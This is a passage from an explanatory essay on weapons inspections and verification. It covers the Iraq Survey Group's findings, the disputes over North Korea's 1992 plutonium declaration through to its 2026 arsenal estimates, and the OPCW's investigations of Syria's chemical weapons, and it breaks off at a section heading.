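From May 2003 to September 2004 the Iraq Survey Group looked for the missing weapons. Its staff visited suspected sites, read captured documents, and questioned Saddam and his officials, some of whom answered in writing as "homework". The group could go almost anywhere without the government's permission, because that government no longer existed. Its findings contradicted most of the CIA's assessment:

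| Program | Claim in August 2002 | Finding in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq had kept up its weapons effort | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign that it made more |
| Biological | Iraq was investing more in weapons | Iraq abandoned the program in late 1995; no direct evidence of a new one |
| Nuclear | Iraq had begun trying to move forward | Saddam ended the program in 1991; no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it |
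| Missiles | Iraq had energized the program | Work sped up after 1998, including on designs that would have broken the range limit |

Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its final months, had been deputy chairman of UNSCOM. According to PBS (2004), he had expected to find more, so this was not the result he was looking for. The recordings also strengthen the group's conclusion, because in them Saddam privately told his inner circle the same thing the searchers later found.

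Individual findings are less certain, partly because detainees feared prosecution and many blamed people who were dead or had fled. The team couldn't examine Iraq's large stock of ordinary munitions, and officials or looters had cleared some sites before it arrived. It found a small number of old chemical munitions and some biological samples that an official had kept until 2003. Duelfer acknowledged a small possibility that other weapons remained.

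The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. The White House's *Global Message* (2004) emphasized this conclusion, which supported the case for the war. The evidence for Saddam's intention is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone. The Survey Group found no written plan for reviving the programs and no staff assigned to plan a revival. It relied on what Saddam's lieutenants understood from long association with him and from his occasional remarks. Saddam may well have avoided putting such a plan in writing, but his lieutenants may also have assumed too much about his intentions.

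### Why a disarmed state kept obstructing

Iraq had a clear reason to lie before late 1995, when it still had a biological program and many documents to hide. It is harder to explain why it later risked an attack to keep inspectors out of certain buildings, when it had almost nothing left to hide.

One explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to believe he was still armed. According to Duelfer's report, as quoted by the Acronym Institute, Saddam said he "purposely gave an ambiguous impression about possession as a deterrent to Iran". But he said this as a prisoner, and he may have preferred to be remembered for a clever bluff than for failing to convince anyone of the truth. Pauly found no new support for the theory in the captured records. They do show Saddam and his advisers repeatedly discussing how to get sanctions lifted, and a successful bluff would have made that harder. But Saddam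 might have kept a bluff secret even from his advisers.

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that Saddam was protecting his own security. Coe and Vaynman build on this work, treating Iraq as an example of the transparency–security trade-off. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid the weapons programs and guarded Saddam, so inspectors couldn't investigate it without learning how his guards worked. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was helping his domestic opponents. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In the recordings, officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

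The locations of the obstructed visits support this explanation. Almost all were sites connected to Saddam's security, whereas a leader trying to look armed could have blocked visits to any suspicious factory. But the explanation doesn't account for Iraq's continued false stories about old stocks. Until the invasion, Iraqi officials knowingly gave the UN a false account of what had happened to bulk biological agent in 1991.

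Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers an explanation that also covers these stories. The dilemma was that revealing more about Iraq's past programs made sanctions relief less likely, but denying them also kept the sanctions in place. Lower-level officials made the problem worse because they feared Saddam's anger if they disclosed the wrong thing and couldn't be sure how far an order to cooperate went. Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to show that these officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

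The Survey Group's findings fit this account. Two scientists who had worked on uranium enrichment kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to resume. The people who had lied about the biological agent did not admit it until several months after the war, when Saddam could no longer punish them. Pauly objects that the theory puts too much blame on Iraq's disorganized bureaucracy. In his view, Iraqi leaders were right to fear that honesty would bring more punishment, because the 1995 disclosures had made other governments more suspicious.

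These explanations can all be partly true because they concern different people and decisions. Saddam could protect his palaces for his own safety while a frightened official lied about a destroyed bomb. Outside observers saw only that Iraq was still obstructing inspections.

### Disarming and proving it

Iraq shows that outside pressure can disarm a government that cheats deliberately, without regime change. The Survey Group concluded that "aggressive" UN inspections forced Saddam to admit the nuclear program and destroy or surrender parts of it. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 operational missiles in July 1991 alone and the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996. Saddam didn't rebuild his chemical weapons, which the Survey Group attributes to his wish to end sanctions or his fear of an attack. Wartime bombing had already destroyed much of the nuclear program and the threat of more bombing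 remained, so the case can't show what inspections alone would have achieved. But it does count against the view that a determined violator will always outlast inspectors.

Iraq disarmed but could not prove it. It eventually declared 157 bombs filled with biological agents. The Survey Group confirmed that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of them, which left up to 25 unaccounted for, and wasn't sure that the declared total was right. In November 1995, Tariq Aziz told Saddam that Iraq must prove it had destroyed its biological bombs, but by then the officials who destroyed them had also destroyed many of the records.

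Scholars disagree about whether inspections could have solved this problem. Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could never prove that Iraq had no secret program. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site continuously, and that the Survey Group managed such a search at modest cost. But the Survey Group did its search after the invasion had removed the government whose survival was at stake. Continuous inspection could also show only that nobody was making weapons now, not what had happened to a bomb that Iraqi soldiers destroyed without witnesses in 1991. A state that has cheated can best prove that it has given up its weapons while it is destroying them.

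### Sanctions without a believable end

In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. His claim was false, since he was still hiding missiles and a biological program, but the complaint shows that he already doubted that concessions would bring sanctions relief. Later meetings show his doubt growing. In early 1995, when Aziz passed on more questions about missiles, Saddam asked why inspectors kept reopening an issue they had closed. By the end of that year, his vice presidents believed that American politics would block relief whatever Iraq did. Saddam several times described Iraq's choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

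If Saddam was right, Iraq gained nothing by admitting more. Each admission made other governments more suspicious and embarrassed the states that defended Iraq at the UN. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that "the biggest problem UNSCOM faced was selling cooperation to the Iraqis". He thought his strategy could work only if sanctions would end once Iraq had disarmed, and that no American leader could risk lifting them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies partly to keep the benefits of a deal, and compliance seemed to bring Iraq none.

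This argument has limits. Sanctions without a clear end discouraged honesty, but they didn't lead Iraq to rearm. Saddam also came to expect relief without further disclosure. Oil smuggling, kickbacks and side deals with neighboring states brought his government more than $11 billion outside UN controls, and by 2000 he had reason to think the embargo was collapsing. In November 2002 he let inspectors return although nobody had offered to lift the sanctions. Pauly concedes that his theory can't explain this decision, and the American military build-up is the most likely reason for it.

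The United States also had a reason to keep the sanctions, because Saddam probably intended to rebuild his weapons once they ended. If the Council had lifted them, it would have relied mainly on long-term monitoring, which he accepted only in 1993 and ended in 1998. France and Russia proposed easing the sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, which would have rewarded honesty while keeping some pressure. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first, so nobody learned whether smaller rewards would have produced fuller declarations.

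## North Korea: evidence from nuclear measurements

North Korea first declared its nuclear material to the IAEA in May 1992, while inspectors were still uncovering what Iraq had hidden. It declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Within months, IAEA analysis of samples from North Korea's plant showed that the declaration was wrong, but nobody has established whether North Korea was hiding a few grams or enough for a weapon.

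### A late declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under Soviet pressure. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) repeats the widespread report that Moscow made membership a condition for supplying nuclear power reactors, which never arrived. The safeguards agreement that the treaty required took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. By then North Korea had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon for six years without inspection.

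The delay was an open breach. American intelligence had spotted the reactor during its construction, and in 1989 the press reported a long, narrow building nearby that looked like a plant for separating plutonium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor's fuel. A state that wants it for weapons must unload the fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

At first North Korea seemed willing to open up. Its foreign minister told a visiting delegation from the Carnegie Endowment that the IAEA "will be able to see anything it likes", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The declaration listed the small reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and the suspected plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korean officials said they had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. They also said they had built no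 pilot plant between a laboratory experiment in the 1970s and this building, which was 180 meters long and six stories high.

### What the samples showed

IAEA inspectors collected plutonium, waste and traces of material from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) explains how the results contradicted North Korea's declaration.

The clearest contradiction was between North Korea's claim that it had separated plutonium only in 1990 and the age of the plutonium traces that inspectors found. Plutonium contains a small amount of plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the purification took place. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 decays in one year, 9 percent in two and 14 percent in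 three. Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handled freshly purified plutonium, and the traces pointed to separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The mixture of plutonium types didn't fit North Korea's declaration either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Plutonium from a single batch of fuel should therefore have the same share of plutonium-240 in the final product, the waste and the residue in the glove boxes. The IAEA found one share in the product and another in the waste and glove boxes, so some of the plutonium had come from other fuel. Hans Blix, who then led the agency, compared the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had both plutonium and waste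 that it hadn't declared.

The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed, so it should have yielded more plutonium.

North Korean officials replied that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements. North Korea supplied few operating records to support its account.

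None of these measurements showed how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A wipe from a glove box shows the age and composition of the plutonium that passed through, but the result can be the same for ten grams as for ten kilograms. IAEA inspectors therefore considered two scenarios. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, it would have gained a few tens of grams at most. If it had secretly unloaded fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, it could have gained several kilograms.

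American intelligence agencies thought the second scenario more likely because they had seen the Yongbyon reactor shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Albright estimated that this was long enough to unload at least half of the fuel, which would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. An August 1994 analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website gives the agencies' own figure as 8 to 9 kilograms and describes their evidence as circumstantial. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis writes in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* that the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the judgment that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

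### Two sites that could have settled the question

The waste from separating plutonium is harder to hide than the plutonium itself. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. At that rate, the separation North Korea declared would have left less than 20 cubic meters, and separating 8 or 9 kilograms would have left between 1,600 and 1,800. Inspectors who could measure and sample all the waste would have had a good chance of determining whether North Korea had separated grams or kilograms.

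One site that looked suspicious in satellite photographs was a building about 150 meters from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early photographs showed two stories, and two trenches that might have held pipes from the laboratory. Workers later piled earth against the lower story, turning it into a basement. Two IAEA officials visited in September 1992 and saw what looked like a one-story building with military equipment inside. They had no instruments that could have found a hidden basement.

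The other site lay outdoors and had the layout of a waste store for a Soviet-supplied research reactor. It closely resembled one IAEA inspectors knew from Tuwaitha in Iraq. In late 1992, photographs showed North Korea covering the site with earth. The road to it disappeared, and trees and shrubs were planted in its place.

The photographs matter most as evidence of intent. Blix said that errors in a state's first declaration are common and usually clear up under closer investigation, so the laboratory results alone could have reflected poor records. The landscaping of a probable waste site while inspectors were visiting the country is much harder to explain as a mistake. The photographs showed that North Korea was concealing something, but they couldn't show how much plutonium it had separated in producing the waste.

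### The special inspection request and the first withdrawal

In late 1992, Blix began by asking for a second visit to the building under North Korea's standing invitation. He thought North Korea would accept this more readily than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea's atomic energy minister didn't refuse, but later messages brought no agreement. IAEA officials went to Pyongyang in January 1993, and another inspection team spent nearly two weeks there discussing the discrepancies. Chayes and Chayes recommend roughly this sequence.

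When the explanations didn't hold up, Blix formally requested special inspections of both sites on 9 February. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. It also objected that the IAEA was using intelligence from a third party, meaning the United States. The IAEA answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it couldn't ignore information about where the missing waste might be. It offered to arrange the visits to protect military secrets, but refused to treat military sites as off limits.

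On 25 February the IAEA's Board of Governors looked at the satellite photographs in a closed meeting and called for access without delay. Fischer thought this set a useful precedent for sharing national intelligence with the agency. North Korea refused to receive inspectors, citing a large American and South Korean military exercise and its own "state of semi-war". On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

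The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the finding rested on North Korea's refusal to give access. The Board also said the agency couldn't verify that no material had gone to weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying that some had. In May the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, for a resolution that did no more than "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations.

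On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend it. North Korea then claimed a "unique NPT status" (letter published by the UN Security Council, 1994), under which it had to accept only limited IAEA inspections. The IAEA held that the full safeguards agreement remained in force and that its inspections could not depend on progress in North Korea's talks with the United States.

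### The 1994 crisis and the Agreed Framework

In the spring of 1994 North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor to replace its fuel, which gave the IAEA another chance to reconstruct the reactor's history. If the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, rods from known positions in the core would show eight years of irradiation. If North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989, the rods would show about five years. The IAEA asked for a few hundred rods from chosen positions.

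North Korea refused and began unloading the reactor in May, working around the clock with a new unloading machine that Western intelligence hadn't known about. Within weeks it was too late to sample rods from known positions in the core. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample rods from the storage pond, but by then no one could have told where in the core each rod had been.

The penalties that followed were small. The IAEA suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid, and North Korea quit the agency. The United States sought Security Council sanctions but had to plan gradual ones because China and Japan opposed stronger measures. North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war. In mid-June former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, where the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the program during talks.

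On 21 October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would stop running its reactor, stop building the two larger ones, close the Radiochemical Laboratory, let the IAEA monitor all of them, and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for an international consortium to build two modern power reactors at a cost of about $4 billion, supply heavy fuel oil until they were ready, and move towards normal relations. The rods containing plutonium would stay in storage in North Korea under IAEA surveillance.

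The agreement postponed the dispute that had started the crisis. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but had to do so before the delivery of key nuclear components. Fischer reports that observers expected this to take at least five to seven years.

### Enrichment, withdrawal and a test

In October 2002 American officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium. Enrichment is the other main route to bomb material, and it uses spinning machines called centrifuges, which can fit in an ordinary-looking building. The Americans said North Korean officials had admitted the work, but North Korea denied making any such admission. The IAEA wrote twice that month to ask for an explanation and received no answer.

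The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in November 2002. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

A state withdrawing from the treaty under Article X must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. It judges for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk, but the notice period gives the others time to react.

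North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Critics object that Article X has no procedure for suspending a notice and restarting it years later. On that view, North Korea had remained a member and owed three more months' notice with a new explanation, so it could have left in April 2003 at the earliest. In September 1993, the campaign group WISE was already reporting that North Korea considered itself outside the treaty while Western lawyers considered it a member. Some lawyers also argue that a state can't use withdrawal to escape a breach it has already committed, but Article X doesn't say so.

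NPT members have never collectively decided whether North Korea validly left the treaty. If it did, the weapons it built afterwards were not violations, though its earlier breaches still were. If it did not, its whole arsenal is a continuing violation. Few governments have wanted to press for a decision, since neither answer would bring inspectors back.

Talks among North Korea, the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea produced a Joint Statement in September 2005. North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing programs and to returning to the NPT at an early date. The other five agreed to discuss providing a power reactor "at an appropriate time". North Korea almost immediately demanded the reactor first, and also protested American action against a bank in Macau that handled its money.

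On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. The Nautilus Institute's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* quotes the American finding that air samples contained radioactive debris and that the explosion had a yield below one kiloton, which is small for a first test. The debris showed that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea had already announced that it had nuclear weapons, so nobody needed to prove that it intended to build them.

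### A bargain that held, or a reward for cheating

Supporters of the Agreed Framework judge it by the plutonium North Korea didn't make. Albright projected what the reactors could have produced without a freeze. Subtracting what he thought the small reactor already contained in 1994 gives these totals for 1995 to 2002:

| Reactors running without a freeze | Plutonium produced by the end of 2002 | Approximate number of weapons at 5 kg each |
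|---|---|---|
| Small reactor only | 40 kg | 8 |
| Small and medium reactors | 240 kg | 48 |
| All three | 600 kg | Not directly comparable, since 360 kg would not be weapons-grade |

The projection assumes the medium reactor would have started in 1997 and the large one in 1998. The US defense secretary at the time expected the medium reactor to take longer, and North Korea's economy was collapsing, so the second and third rows may be too high. Even so, North Korea never finished either reactor, and this effect of the freeze outlasted the agreement.

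Lewis also argues that stopping further plutonium production was worthwhile whether or not North Korea already had enough for a bomb. Nobody knew in 1994 whether it did, and a policy that depended on knowing would have failed if the intelligence was wrong. He quotes the American negotiators Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci, who wrote that officials thought it more urgent to protect the present and future than "to unravel the past".

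Critics thought the 1994 agreement paid North Korea to stop something it should never have started, and they expected other states to copy North Korea. They also charged that the promised power reactors could help it make weapons. Albright and Higgins (2000) tried to rebut this claim in *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*. Fischer observed that no critic in 1994 seemed to have a credible alternative. The criticism became stronger once it emerged that North Korea had pursued enrichment during the freeze. The agreement mostly concerned the plutonium plants, but it also committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants.

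Little is known about how far the enrichment work had gone. Pakistan's president at the time, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied almost two dozen centrifuges. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that might produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year by about the middle of the decade. In 2007 American officials expressed less confidence. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea did work on enrichment during the freeze, but no inspector ever measured that work, and two dozen centrifuges are far fewer than a bomb program needs.

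North Korea cheated on a part of the bargain that inspectors couldn't see while keeping the part they could. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict this, because cameras at a known reactor detect a restart at once, while a small centrifuge workshop could be anywhere in the country. The case doesn't fit either school neatly. Consultation revealed the discrepancies but didn't resolve them. Help and monitoring then stopped plutonium production for eight years, but only after the United States had threatened sanctions. The consortium also fell behind, pouring the first reactor's foundations in August 2002, a year before the target date for completing both reactors.

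North Korea's plutonium stock grew after the freeze ended. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that North Korea had one weapon, perhaps two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* (2003). North Korea reprocessed the stored rods in 2003, and Lewis gives Albright's estimate that they yielded 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium. By October 2005 the Institute for Science and International Security's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* (2005) put the total separated at 15 to 38 kilograms, enough for three to nine weapons.

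Even those one or two weapons may not have existed. In 2008 North Korea declared that it had produced a total of 37 kilograms of plutonium, and still denied having separated any significant amount before 2003. Albright said that thousands of pages of its reactor records were consistent with this and would have been very hard to forge. Lewis noted that if the denial was true, the American decision to let the Agreed Framework collapse had allowed North Korea to go from no bombs to several. The suspicious shutdown, the laboratory discrepancies and the buried waste site remain unexplained. American negotiators wanted to check the declaration by taking samples, but the talks broke down over the rules for doing so, and North Korea expelled the last inspectors in 2009.

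### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA concluded that it had to look for nuclear activities that states hadn't declared. It did some of this in North Korea under its existing powers, by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material and using satellite photographs from member states. In 1997 its Board approved a model for the voluntary Additional Protocol.

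Besides its nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol must report its uranium mines, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, its manufacture and export of certain equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any place on such a site at 24 hours' notice, or in some cases two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also visit other locations to resolve a question and take samples to check for traces of nuclear material. The state can shield secrets during a visit as long as inspectors can still do their work.

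This would have helped at Yongbyon in 1992. North Korea would have had to account for the building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, and inspectors could have asked to see its basement as a routine matter. Fischer described special inspections as "very confrontational", and a government under pressure can more easily accept a visit that many other states also receive. The reporting rules might also have prompted earlier questions about imported centrifuge parts.

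But the protocol depends on consent. A state can decline to sign it, as North Korea did, or sign it and later refuse access. North Korea's ordinary safeguards agreement already gave the IAEA the right to seek access to the two sites, and North Korea refused. The protocol makes hidden work more likely to be discovered and a refusal more conspicuous, but the response still depends on the Security Council, which did very little in 1993.

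### The arsenal in 2026

The IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea, so it now relies on satellite images and photographs published by North Korean state media. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, the agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing photographs of a June 2026 visit by Kim Jong Un with images of the building under construction. The plant can hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The IAEA also saw signs that an enlarged plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had started operating in January.

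In November the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, reported another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant. The extension looked complete from the outside by late October. Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* adds that the old 5-megawatt reactor probably still operates and that a newer one has run since April.

Estimates of output are rough. Infobae's *Corea del Norte construyó una nueva planta de enriquecimiento de uranio* (2026) cites a 2025 calculation by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, that 28 cascades could make about 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for three or four warheads. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the latest reprocessing campaign yielded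 four to six kilograms of plutonium, enough for about one weapon. If both figures are roughly right, the new enrichment plant alone could add more warheads in a year than the reactor whose fuel caused the 1993 crisis. But nobody outside North Korea knows how many centrifuges are running or how well they work. Grossi said in Seoul in April 2026 that increases in production were "not easy to calculate" without visiting the site (Euronews, 2026).

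Estimates of North Korea's arsenal differ by about a factor of two. In August 2026 President Donald Trump said that North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons. South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told lawmakers the next day that the number was generally thought to be 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). Ahn said his numbers came from private research institutes.

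## Syria: evidence from field samples and a successor government

For more than a decade, the OPCW, the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), suspected that Syrian President Bashar al-Assad's government had declared only part of its chemical arsenal. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government opened suspected sites to inspectors, who found munitions that Assad's officials had never declared. In North Korea, by contrast, the IAEA never got to dig where the government had probably buried its nuclear waste.

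Unlike the Soviet Union, North Korea or Iraq after 1991, Syria used the weapons it was hiding. Its attacks left casualties, contaminated soil and munition fragments, so investigators could collect evidence without entering Syria's depots and laboratories.

### Ghouta and the declaration of 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, during the civil war that had begun in 2011, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit opposition-held suburbs in Ghouta, the farming belt around Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations. In September they reported clear evidence that rockets had carried sarin, but their mandate didn't allow them to say who had fired them. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch and others concluded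 that government forces were involved, based on the weapons, their flight paths and the scale of the attack. Assad's government blamed the opposition but presented no supporting evidence.

Syria belonged to the Geneva Protocol, which bans only the use of chemical weapons, but not to the CWC, so it could still lawfully own them. Within weeks, it agreed to join the CWC and hand over its stockpile. It did so under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes by the United States and its allies, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

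Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a plan for destroying the weapons, and the UN Security Council endorsed it the same day in Resolution 2118 (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2013). The resolution threatened measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria didn't comply. The Secretary-General confirmed in a letter (United Nations, 2013) that the OPCW and the UN had set up a Joint Mission on 16 October to carry out the plan.

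Syria declared 26 locations and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. *Syria's CW declaration*, written by a specialist that autumn and published in The Trench, called the declaration a third larger than people had assumed. Declaring more than outsiders expected did not show that Syria had declared everything, because their assumptions were a poor measure of what it owned.

In 2014, the Joint Mission removed Syria's declared chemicals while the country was at war. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) gives the total as 1,308 metric tons. Other countries destroyed the chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

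### Ten years of questions

In 2014 the OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team to check what Syria had declared about its chemical weapons program. The team visited sites, took samples, interviewed people who had worked on the program and asked Syrian officials to explain inconsistencies. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but its explanations tended to leave other questions open.

By May 2026 the OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved seven, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The OPCW was concerned that the other 19 might involve large quantities of undeclared chemical agents and munitions.

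The 25th round of talks took place in autumn 2023, more than two and a half years after the previous one, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. Syria then sent a diplomatic note explaining the results of samples that the team had taken at two sites, and the OPCW began translating and analyzing it. That December, a UN official told the Security Council that Syria's declaration still could not be considered "accurate and complete".

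As in North Korea, a discrepancy didn't prove a lie, because Syria was at war and officials may lose records or die. But by then investigators had also concluded that Assad's forces were still using sarin years after the declared stockpile had left the country.

### How investigators prove an attack

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. Its investigators collect soil, debris, and blood or tissue from victims, and send samples to more than one laboratory to compare the results. They examine the crater and the remains of the munition to work out how the munition arrived. They interview survivors, doctors and rescue workers and compare their accounts with medical records and videos. To rule out tampering, investigators need an unbroken record of who held each sample between collection and analysis, called a chain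 of custody.

That record is hard to keep in a war. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in northwestern Syria. The area was too dangerous for the investigators to visit, so they couldn't vouch for soil that other people had collected there. Instead they went to Turkey, where many victims had been taken, and watched doctors take samples during autopsies. Samples that the Syrian government gave them from the town also contained sarin. Because the evidence came from opposing sides, tampering by one side couldn't easily explain all the results.

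None of this established who had dropped the sarin. That was the job of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council had created in 2015 and the UN and the OPCW ran together. In October 2017 it concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. The crater appeared to have been made by a bomb dropped from the air, and Syrian aircraft had been in the area that morning. Chemical traces in the sarin also suggested that its makers had used an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, samples of which the OPCW had kept. The Mechanism blamed the Islamic State for other attacks, which used sulfur mustard.

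The Mechanism published the Khan Shaykhun finding in its last report, when its mandate was about to expire. In October and November 2017, Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed several Security Council resolutions to extend the mandate. Russian diplomats said the Mechanism's methods were unsound, partly because its investigators hadn't gone to Khan Shaykhun.

Governments that wanted attribution to continue took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special conference of members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify perpetrators. The new Investigation and Identification Team examines attacks that the OPCW considers confirmed or likely and on which the Mechanism issued no report, so it didn't reopen Khan Shaykhun. The team's standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than criminal courts use. The OPCW passes what it collects to a UN body that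 helps prosecutors.

The team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah, a town near Khan Shaykhun, on three days in March 2017. It thought such attacks would have required orders from senior military commanders, but it reached no firm conclusions about the chain of command. It later also attributed to the air force chlorine attacks at Saraqib in February 2018 and at Douma, in Ghouta, that April. In Douma, 43 people died after two chlorine cylinders hit apartment buildings.

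Chlorine is a common industrial chemical used to treat water, and a state may keep it for such purposes without declaring it as a weapon. A chlorine attack breaks the CWC but doesn't show that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Sarin has no such everyday use, so if Syrian forces dropped it in 2017, their government must have kept sarin or its ingredients after 2014, or made more. Either would mean it was hiding something from the OPCW.

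### The objections and the replies

L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts that Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons. The Russian defense ministry first said that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of toxic munitions in Khan Shaykhun. Russian and Syrian officials later suggested that someone had set off a device on the ground. These explanations are hard to reconcile. The Joint Investigative Mechanism considered a ground explosion but judged an aerial bomb more likely. It also disclosed evidence that seemed to conflict with this finding, including hospital records that listed dozens of patients as arriving before the attack. It suspected poor record-keeping or staging but didn't think the discrepancies changed its conclusion.

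Douma led to a more serious dispute, because some of the doubts came from inside the OPCW. In 2019 someone leaked an assessment by an OPCW engineer who thought it more likely that the cylinders had been placed by hand. Russia had claimed that rebels staged the attack, and it treated the leak as confirmation. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, replied that the engineer had worked without access to all the evidence. The attribution team later commissioned further analysis of how the cylinders had landed, considered the staging theory and rejected it. The leak is still a reasonable argument for publishing more of the technical work, since outsiders had to choose between experts whose data they couldn't fully see.

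Other objections concern the OPCW itself. At a Security Council meeting in March 2026, Russia's delegate compared the attribution team's latest report to a "B-grade action movie" and said that neither testimony nor evidence supported it. China's delegate said the team had been "highly controversial" from the start. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme*. OPCW members also still dispute the team's authority. Several delegations raised the issue at the 2025 conference, and Arias responded by explaining the background to the 2018 decision, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

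Russia also defended Syria's declaration, telling the Security Council in December 2023 that Syria had fully met its obligations. Unlike the arguments about craters and cylinders, this claim could be tested by looking for weapons.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

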